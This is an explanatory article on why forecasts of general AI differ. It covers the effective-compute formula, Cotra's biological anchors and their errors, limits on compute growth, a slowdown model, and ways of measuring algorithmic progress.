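# Why forecasts of general AI depend so heavily on assumptions about compute, algorithms and generality

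## What goes into an estimate of when general AI will arrive

General AI, usually called AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they can. A timeline is a forecast of when some stated level of AI will arrive. Governments, companies and safety researchers use timelines to judge how long they have to prepare, but the forecasts of well-informed people differ by many years.

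In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil compared their expectations for AI on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo is an author at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, and Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every cognitive task, in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

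The two dates are thirteen years apart, but they refer to different events. Superintelligence is a level of ability, while full automation, on most readings, also requires machines to take over the work, much of which is physical. The forecasts are closer when they concern the same milestone. Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance that AI more competent than any human expert would arrive before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed that this is not a huge difference. The remaining difference comes mostly from their views on how much AI could speed up AI research with a fixed stock of chips.

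### What has to arrive

Much of the spread among published dates comes from forecasters dating different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, listed the events people may have in mind when they talk about timelines, from an AI system with particular capabilities, through AI taking over AI research, to the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The AI Futures Project divides capability into steps. Its Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Its Superhuman AI Researcher is the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected the researcher milestone in 2027, but gave only a 35–65% chance that AI able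 to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

An estimate also depends on how demanding the definition of AGI is. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is much easier to reach than the level of top experts on virtually all of them. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord finds it debatable whether AGI has already arrived, and mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that the best current AI should count. Ord would set a higher standard, and compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see plainly from the valley even though they cannot say exactly when they enter it.

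The definition's generality requirement excludes older successes such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Each far exceeds people at one thing, but neither skill helps with drafting a contract. Such ability is called narrow because it covers some kinds of task and does not carry over to most others. Current models are much broader, and Genewein and colleagues describe them as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

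Forecasts of general AI can depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the RAND research institute, attribute the later date to a more demanding target, which requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation is doubtful, because the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) paraphrases the question as asking when all occupations become fully *automatable*, which also concerns what machines can do. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and much of the 69-year gap is probably a reaction to the phrasing.

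Sarma and colleagues usefully distinguish between when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, when it is used in widespread products, and when it has measurable effects on society. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 does not contradict an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045.

### Medians and ranges

A median date is the one by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, and it may not be the most likely year. Ord illustrates this with Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates). The single most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%, and the median was 2030. The 10th percentile, the date by which arrival had a one-in-ten chance, was 2027, and the 90th percentile was after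 2050.

Kokotajlo's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is more than twenty years wide, but it still leaves a one in five chance that the true date falls outside it.

Forecasts of this kind nearly always have a long tail of late dates, because general AI cannot arrive earlier than today but could be delayed indefinitely. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, twelve years away, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years. Transformative AI here loosely means AI powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were wrong and to double the pace of science and technology. Ord objects to single numbers because a listener who hears "four years" will understand something like "three to five", when the forecaster may mean anything from next year to the middle of the century. Similarly, someone who heard only Erdil's "2040" would not guess that Erdil also sees a serious chance that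 AI will surpass every human expert within about two years.

### The basic calculation

Many forecasts rest on a short calculation about computing power. It starts with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Developers also find better methods, so the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls over time. Forecasters call this algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year.

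*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 took 1.9 × 10²¹ operations to train and GPT-4, about four years later, took 2.1 × 10²⁵, roughly 10,000 times as many. If better algorithms also made each operation worth three times as much every year, they multiplied that growth by about 80 over the four years, so effective compute rose nearly a millionfold. Counting the improvements that developers make after the main training run raises the figure to nearer ten million, so estimates of growth depend on what the forecaster counts even for models that already exist.

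To turn this into a date, suppose effective compute today is E and multiplies by g every year. After t years it is E × gᵗ. General AI arrives, on this picture, when that product reaches the required amount R. Solving for t gives:

years to arrival = log(R / E) / log(g)

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, their combined growth is 12 times a year. At that rate, a millionfold gap, about the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4, takes 5.6 years to close (log 1,000,000 / log 12 = 6 / 1.08). Genewein and colleagues get a similar rate by multiplying three annual factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 as a cautious figure. At that rate, the same gap takes six years.

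All of these inputs are uncertain. For algorithmic progress alone, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, reports published estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table below gives the years to arrival for three gaps and four growth rates. The fastest rate, 240-fold a year, combines fourfold growth in training compute with the highest of those estimates. The 4.5-fold rate applies if spending stops growing while chips and algorithms keep improving as before, and the 1.5-fold rate applies if only chips improve.

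| Gap in effective compute | Growth 240× a year | Growth 12× a year | Growth 4.5× a year | Growth 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 1.3 years | 2.8 years | 4.6 years | 17 years |
| A million | 2.5 years | 5.6 years | 9.2 years | 34 years |
| A trillion | 5.0 years | 11.1 years | 18.4 years | 68 years |

The table helps show where decades of disagreement come from, although hardly anyone would defend its two extreme corners. The estimated date depends on the logarithm of the gap, so misjudging the gap by a factor of ten shifts the date by only eleven months if growth is 12 times a year, but by nearly six years if growth is 1.5 times a year. The growth rate matters much less when the gap is small. With a thousandfold gap, growth of 12 times a year and growth of 4.5 times a year give dates less than two years apart.

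### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula assumes that enough effective compute will produce general AI, and forecasters who use it generally know that this is an assumption. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts by assuming that a model's time horizon is a function of its effective training compute. Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Genewein and colleagues consider it tractable to forecast the growth of compute but hard to forecast how that growth will translate into ability.

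The estimate depends heavily on how ability rises with effective compute. If each equal step in ability takes ten times the effective compute of the step before, then tenfold growth in effective compute each year raises ability by one step a year. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, the same growth raises it tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between. Scaling laws, the measured regularities that relate a model's performance to its compute and data, have predicted improvement well over limited ranges, with some known breakdowns. This record supports extrapolating a little further, but it is weaker support for extrapolating by a factor of a trillion. It is also possible that more compute and gradual refinement of current methods will not produce some necessary ability, in which case R has no value and the formula gives no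 date.

A related assumption is that algorithms that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities also bring new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress both as the fall in training compute needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability from a fixed amount of compute. Most published rates describe the first, but a forecast of general AI depends on new abilities. A method that lets a small model match last year's large one may do little to improve the largest model.

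Assuming constant growth is the other big simplification. Suppose effective compute grows 12 times a year for three years, and then spending levels off and growth falls to 4.5 times a year. Closing the millionfold gap would take 7.2 years instead of 5.6. Suppose instead that AI begins to do useful research after those three years and progress doubles in pace, so that effective compute grows 144 times a year. The gap would then close in 4.3 years. Both changes are plausible, and they could happen together. Genewein and colleagues describe competing forces that speed research up and slow it down, and say the difference in their rates is hard to measure early on but decisive later. Mowshowitz similarly says that with exponentials, small changes in acceleration can dramatically change when things happen.

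### Where forecasters get their numbers

Compute-based models put an explicit estimate of the required compute into a calculation like the one above. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, written in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy. It estimated the requirement from the computing power of the brain, the computation in a human lifetime and the computation in all of evolution. Its median date for AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution was around 2050. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* instead uses scaling laws to put an upper bound on the compute that such AI would need, and as of March 2026 its median was about 2033. The seventeen-year gap comes partly from newer data, since Cotra had already moved her estimate to about 2040 by 2022, and partly from the choice of anchor.

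Trend extrapolation avoids estimating R directly. The forecaster extends a measured series, such as time horizon, to a level that seems high enough. The result depends heavily on the choice of curve. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, which used a trend that steepens over time, gave 2029 as the arrival date for the Automated Coder. Switching to a plain exponential, with every other setting unchanged, moved the date five years later, to 2034. A plain exponential at the faster pace of the most recent data gave 2030. Events have since overtaken these dates.

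Surveys and forecasting sites instead pool people's judgements, and their results depend on how the question is worded. In early 2026, the Metaculus community forecast for AGI was about 2033, using a definition that is easier to satisfy than many others.

Forecasts can use base rates to avoid detailed assumptions about AI. Tom Davidson's work on "semi-informative priors" (2021) starts from Laplace's law of succession, under which the chance of success on the next attempt, after n failures, is 1/(n + 2). If each year of AI research counts as one attempt, seventy years without general AI give a 1 in 72 chance that it arrives the year after. Davidson modifies the rule and tries other definitions of an attempt. The result still depends on how compute is treated, because counting growth in the compute used for AI research as more attempts moves the central estimate from the middle of the century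 to as early as the 2030s.

Sarma and colleagues reviewed all of these approaches in early 2026. They write that "parameter sensitivity is extreme" in compute-based models, and that modest changes in the biological estimates can move the date by decades. They rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust signals and specific dates as poor ones, partly because nobody can yet score a forecaster on the arrival of AGI. The ratings cover how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate it is. Language models drafted most of the review's text under human direction, and it contains no new data, but anyone can check its point about sensitivity by changing the inputs to the formula.

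A set of forecasts from November 2026 looks much less sensitive to assumptions. Lifland and colleagues extended several different trends to the Superhuman AI Researcher, and all gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. This fits the top row of the table, since reasonable growth rates give similar dates if the remaining gap is small. Whether the gap is small is a separate question. Several of the trends draw on closely related evidence about one company, Anthropic, including its own figures on how much of its research it has automated and an estimate of its pace of progress by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be. The forecasts also concern AI research, which is only part of the cognitive work that general AI would have to do.

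## Compute: how much is needed and how fast it grows

Nobody can measure how much effective compute general AI requires until someone has built it, so forecasters usually use the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence, as a stand-in. They can estimate how many operations the brain performs per second, then extend the trend in computer speeds to estimate when machines will match that speed.

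### Matching the brain's speed

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began making such estimates in the early 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls counting the brain's switching operations and getting about a trillion (10¹²) a second, when AI researchers' computers ran at about a million. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field instead needed several theoretical breakthroughs on the scale of Newton's and Einstein's. Any forecast based on computing power has to assume that McCarthy was at least partly wrong.

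Moravec later switched to the retina, because robot vision programs did a similar job and so could be used to convert between nerve tissue and computer instructions. The human retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of an image, ten times a second. An efficient program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina's processing circuitry, so *Rise of the Robots* estimates that matching the brain would take roughly 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second. In the 1980s Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by weight, which gave a figure one-tenth as large.

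According to the AI Futures Project, Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would run on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive by 2040. The tenfold rise in Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed explains little of this delay. Moravec believed that computing power per dollar was doubling every year by the late 1990s, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes a little over three years. A bigger change was in which computers had to reach the target. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) put the largest supercomputers within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power and expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so he looked instead to computers costing about $1,000, which he expected to match the brain in the 2020s. The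 1988 forecast had already put personal computers twenty years behind supercomputers.

Ray Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was higher. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, estimates that imitating what each region of the brain does would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and projects that $1,000 would buy this by about 2023. Simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection would take 10¹⁹. Kurzweil thought computing power per dollar was doubling every year. At that rate, the thousandfold difference means the more detailed simulation would reach the same price ten years later. Hardware was only part of the forecast. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the book predicts that in 2029 a machine will be able to pass the Turing test by holding a conversation that a judge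 cannot tell from a person's.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also reasoned from computing power. He argued that faster computers let researchers search through more candidate programs and succeed with a less efficient one. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reported Legg's forecast as 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. His forecast has barely changed since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and reports that Legg expects full AGI three to six years later.

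All three forecasters assumed that human-level ability would follow once the hardware was good enough. Moravec stated this assumption openly and proposed a test of it. If it is wrong, machines will still lack some human skill even after computers match the whole brain. A more practical problem is that operations per second measure the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. Modern AI systems get most of their abilities from training, and a computer fast enough to run a finished system may be far too slow to train it.

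### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the cost of training a single transformative model, meaning one that would have at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution when run in many copies. In its summary of the report, Epoch AI splits the forecast into how much compute training would require with 2020 algorithms and when a developer could afford it.

To estimate how much compute is needed, Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and weighted them by plausibility. The weights add up to 90%, and the other 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

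| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
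| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after a million to a billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. Cotra used an estimate that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in that time. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because human technology tends to be less efficient than its natural counterparts and partly because AI models need more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She then gave less weight to very low values, because several companies could already have afforded that much compute and no transformative model had appeared.

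*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* objects to the factor of 1,000. The figure of 10¹⁵ already describes what a computer would need to do the brain's work, so a further penalty for human inefficiency counts the same thing twice. It also argues that if the brain uses a learning algorithm nobody has discovered yet, the fact that nobody has trained such a model with so little compute is no evidence against the anchor. Both points are reasonable, but the second depends on a discovery whose date is unknown, so a forecast based on it would mostly be a forecast of when that discovery will happen.

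Cotra puts most of the weight on the neural network anchors. They assume a model that does as much computation per second of experience as the brain, and use scaling laws to estimate how many examples a model of that size must learn from. The remaining input is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that answers true-or-false questions gets that feedback almost at once, while one that runs a business might not get it for months. This is different from the time horizon that METR measures. Each thousandfold increase in effective horizon length multiplies the compute needed for training by several hundred, and Cotra named horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

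The anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude, and the evolution anchor is itself uncertain. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed as much as a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. Summaries of her report give different figures for the total computation, including 10⁴⁵.

Cotra then estimated how much compute a developer could afford. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Together, these assumptions imply that effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, it would take about 33 years to grow by thirteen orders of magnitude, the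 gap between the lowest anchor and the highest. The limits on spending and on how far the price can fall would make it take longer.

The calculation gave an 8% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She thought the model's probabilities were probably too high for early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for later dates, because researchers would by then have found other ways to build transformative AI.

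### Which inputs were wrong

Six years later, the writer Scott Alexander reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and credited Cotra with foreseeing that larger training runs would drive progress and that effective compute would be a useful measure of it. Her spending and price forecasts were also close. But she and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's data, it grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, combining a 3.6-fold increase from more computing with a 3.0-fold increase from better algorithms.

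Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year when the true figure was closer to 200%. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress because she expected a transformative task to be harder to optimise than a simple benchmark. Alexander points out that later research found faster gains on harder tasks, where there was more room for improvement. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

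The review's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each error mattered. Alexander says compute would have to grow by twelve orders of magnitude from about 10²³ operations in 2020. The table applies the formula from the previous section.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to cross twelve orders | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast, 3.6× a year | 21.6 | 2041 |
| Corrected for computing only, 4.7× | 17.9 | 2037 |
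| Corrected for algorithms only, 8.3× | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Corrected for both, 10.7× | 11.7 | 2031 |

Correcting only the figure for algorithms brings the date forward by more than eight years, while correcting only the figure for computing brings it forward by less than four. Much of the computing error comes from the length of training runs, which both forecasters had left out. These dates are simplified because the table treats the requirement as a single known number and growth as constant. In the full model, Davidson had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by including AI's ability to speed up research. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into that version in 2025, the result was 2030.

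The anchors, which took up most of the report and drew most of the ridicule, made little difference to the forecast. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimate. This supports the blogger Nostalgebraist's complaint that a model that looks complicated can depend on one or two inputs. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had identified a related flaw, which was that the model used single values for the rates of progress when it should have used ranges. If Cotra had treated 30% a year as the middle of a wide range, the model would have assigned early dates a probability well above 8%.

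Alexander concludes that Cotra's model was sound apart from a few inputs. That is plausible but hard to confirm before transformative AI exists, because the only support so far for the corrected date of 2030 is that it matches other people's forecasts. Cotra's forecast also includes AI's economic effect, which could come years after AI is able to cause it.

Part of the forecast can already be roughly checked. The largest known training run when Epoch AI compiled its summary of findings was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, matching that run with 2020 methods would have taken about 10²⁹ operations. This exceeds the lifetime anchor, and Grok 4 did not transform the world, so Cotra was right to give that anchor little weight. The medium-horizon anchor is about 250,000 times higher still. If growth continues at 10.7 times a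 year, it will close that gap in a little over five years, which again gives a date around 2030.

### Where the growth comes from

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Epoch AI measured a slightly lower long-run rate of about fourfold a year for notable models from 2010 to 2022.

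A training run uses more compute if the developer buys more chips, gets more performance for each dollar, or runs the chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49, which together imply that training compute grows by a factor of about 5.2 a year. The growth in cost includes the effect of longer runs, which use more chip time. Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, so spending on the chips in use at any one moment has grown by a factor of about 2.5.

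training compute = spending on chips × performance per dollar × length of run
5.2 = 2.5 × 1.49 × 1.4

These rates cover slightly different periods, so the split is approximate. It also leaves out how fully developers use their chips, which Epoch AI found grew by only about 1.1 times a year in a small sample. Still, by this estimate, spending has contributed more than half of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Cheaper computing alone, the basis of Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts, would have taken more than five years to produce a tenfold increase.

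### What could slow it

Run length is likely to stop growing first. If a developer trains a model for too long, a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it. Epoch AI puts the useful maximum at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth falls from 5.2 to 3.7 times a year unless developers compensate with more chips.

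Spending has a less definite limit, but it cannot keep growing at this pace for long. According to a November 2026 item listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Fourfold annual growth would take that to about $2.6 trillion a year by late 2029. Epoch AI puts the whole industry's capital expenditure on AI near $1 trillion a year. If that grew 2.5 times a year for three more years, it would reach almost $16 trillion, more than a tenth of world economic output. Investors might pay for this if AI were already doing a large share of the world's work, but the forecast would then assume much of what it was meant to predict.

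Chip production also constrains the largest developers. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If training runs grow fivefold a year while the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of new chips doubles every year. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their share because others held most AI compute. Once they hold a large share themselves, their growth will depend on total production. An item from March 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* attributes the 2025 bottleneck to high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit), not to the supply of processors themselves.

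Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* draws on the listing documents of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and finds that final runs took less than half of that spending. A company could therefore enlarge its final run by doing fewer experiments, but it would probably find fewer algorithmic improvements.

Power and construction add delays. The largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the capacity of the largest site would grow about 2.2 times a year, well short of the fivefold annual trend, so developers would need to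 train across several sites to keep up.

Opinions differ more about data. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a shortage of good text by training models on data the models generate themselves, in simulations or by acting in the world. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was less sure in December 2025. He moved his own forecast somewhat later than that of the project's model, partly because synthetic data might be hard to rely on.

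Predictions that progress in computing would soon stall have a poor record. Moravec described engineers warning in the mid-1970s that chip components could not get much smaller than three micrometres, and a similar round of articles in 1996. Both times the industry overcame the obstacles, and progress sped up after the 1970s warnings. But those warnings were about the physics of chips, and better chips now account for the smaller part of the growth in compute. The current case for a slowdown rests on how large a share of money and production compute can take up, and clever engineering does less to relax those limits.

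This is why growth slows around 2030 in many models. The limits allow a few more years at close to the current pace, but not ten. Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030. Genewein and colleagues think the pace may last at least until the end of the decade, but also that progress under current methods may reach its natural limits by then. When the AI Futures Project lowered its projections for the leading company's compute and workforce, its predicted date for full automation of coding slipped by about a year.

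### A forecast with slower compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025, works out how much later AI would reach a given time horizon, the length of task it can complete, if compute grew more slowly. Its model has two equations. One makes time horizon Y depend on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

The other describes how algorithms improve, where E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments:

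dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of improvement, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As algorithms get better, A^β rises and slows further improvement unless experimental compute grows enough to offset it. The growth rate of algorithms therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, and would fall toward zero if experimental compute stopped growing.

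A slowdown in compute therefore slows AI progress both by limiting the size of training runs and by slowing improvements in algorithms. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill, Snodin and Becker infer that they are related by a power law. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow together, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

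They tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. After allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute. By their estimate of that slope, ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude but levels off somewhat at the top, and they do not consider it decisive.

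The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that spending then keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. On these assumptions, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, four years later than if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. If the levelling-off in the test is real, the delays are longer. For week-long tasks at a 50% success rate, the delay grows from two years to seven.

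The most debatable assumption is that compute for experiments is the only thing that limits algorithmic research. The paper adopts it partly for simplicity, and states that it rules out AI improving its own software ever faster without more chips. The paper also tests a version of the model that includes human researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45%. But this test doesn't cover the case in which AI systems do the research, because their numbers and speed could grow much faster than any company's staff.

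The forecast's dates are already out of date. It extends a trend in which time horizon doubled every seven months, but by the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project was citing a recent doubling time of about four months. With a faster trend, AI reaches more milestones before compute growth slows, so the slowdown delays those milestones less. The faster trend does not shorten the delay for milestones that AI has not reached by then.

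### Why a slowdown stretches the later dates

To see the effect on a whole forecast, suppose that a forecaster at the end of 2026 considers every size of the remaining gap in effective compute, from zero to ten orders of magnitude, equally likely. The chance that general AI arrives in a given year is then proportional to the number of orders of magnitude that developers cross that year. In each row below, effective compute grows 12-fold a year until the end of 2030, as in the previous section's example. The rows differ only in how fast it grows after that.

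| Growth after 2030 | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2035 | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, 12× a year | 43% | 97% | 2031 | 2035 |
| Only chips and algorithms improve, 4.5× | 43% | 76% | 2032 | 2038 |
| Chips improve and algorithms slow with compute, 2.25× | 43% | 61% | 2032 | 2044 |

The slowdown leaves the chance of arrival by 2030 unchanged but lowers the chance in each later year, from about 11% to 3.5% in the bottom row. The years before 2030 are therefore the most likely. The slowdown delays the median arrival date by little more than a year and the 90th percentile by nine years.

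If 2030 passes without general AI, a forecaster who expects no slowdown in compute growth should, in this example, be almost certain that it will arrive within the following five years. Under the slowdown in the bottom row, the chance would be only about 31%. The two slowdown rows differ only in whether algorithms can keep improving at the old pace when compute for experiments grows more slowly.

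## Algorithms: how fast the same ability gets cheaper

If compute grows more slowly after 2030, the date of general AI will depend largely on how fast algorithms improve and whether they can keep improving without more compute. Forecasters know much less about this than about compute. The main error in Cotra's forecast was its assumed rate of algorithmic progress, and current central estimates of that rate still range from about 2.5-fold to 60-fold a year.

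### Fixing the ability and tracking the compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much training compute developers needed to reach a fixed level of ability in different years. If the figure falls from 10²⁴ operations to 2 × 10²³ in a year, training has become five times as efficient. Any improvement that doesn't come from more compute counts as algorithmic progress, including improvement from better training data.

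Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition study, which Cotra relied on, used the performance of AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, as its fixed level. They rebuilt 15 popular models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the level the researcher picks. An early model can reach an easy level with a little extra compute, which makes algorithms seem to matter little, but it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard level, which makes algorithms seem to explain almost everything.

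The standard figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold improvement each year. The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. With updated data, its 95% interval for the yearly improvement runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

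The statistical model falsely assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill of METR has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

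### One scale for many benchmarks

Tests also wear out. Early language models score zero on the hardest current maths problems, and current models get nearly everything right on the tests of 2020, so no single test covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, gets round this by joining many tests together. It gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts the model's score as

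score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores climb from near zero to near perfect as capability rises. A computer then adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until they fit the data as well as possible, which in this case meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

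Models that took several tests make it possible to compare results across those tests. Suppose one model scores 90% on an old test and 30% on a new one, and a second model scores 60% on the new one. The fit will place the second model higher, even if it never took the old test. Chess ratings similarly rank players who have never played each other. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy language test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

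The fit uses no dates and no compute figures, so researchers can compare its results with both. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. To find how much of this came from algorithms, the paper uses a second equation:

C = k × log F + b

Here F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The paper estimates k from families of models that share data and methods but differ in size, and gets an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. By the same equation, better algorithms account for slightly more than half of the annual rise in frontier capability, and more compute for the rest.

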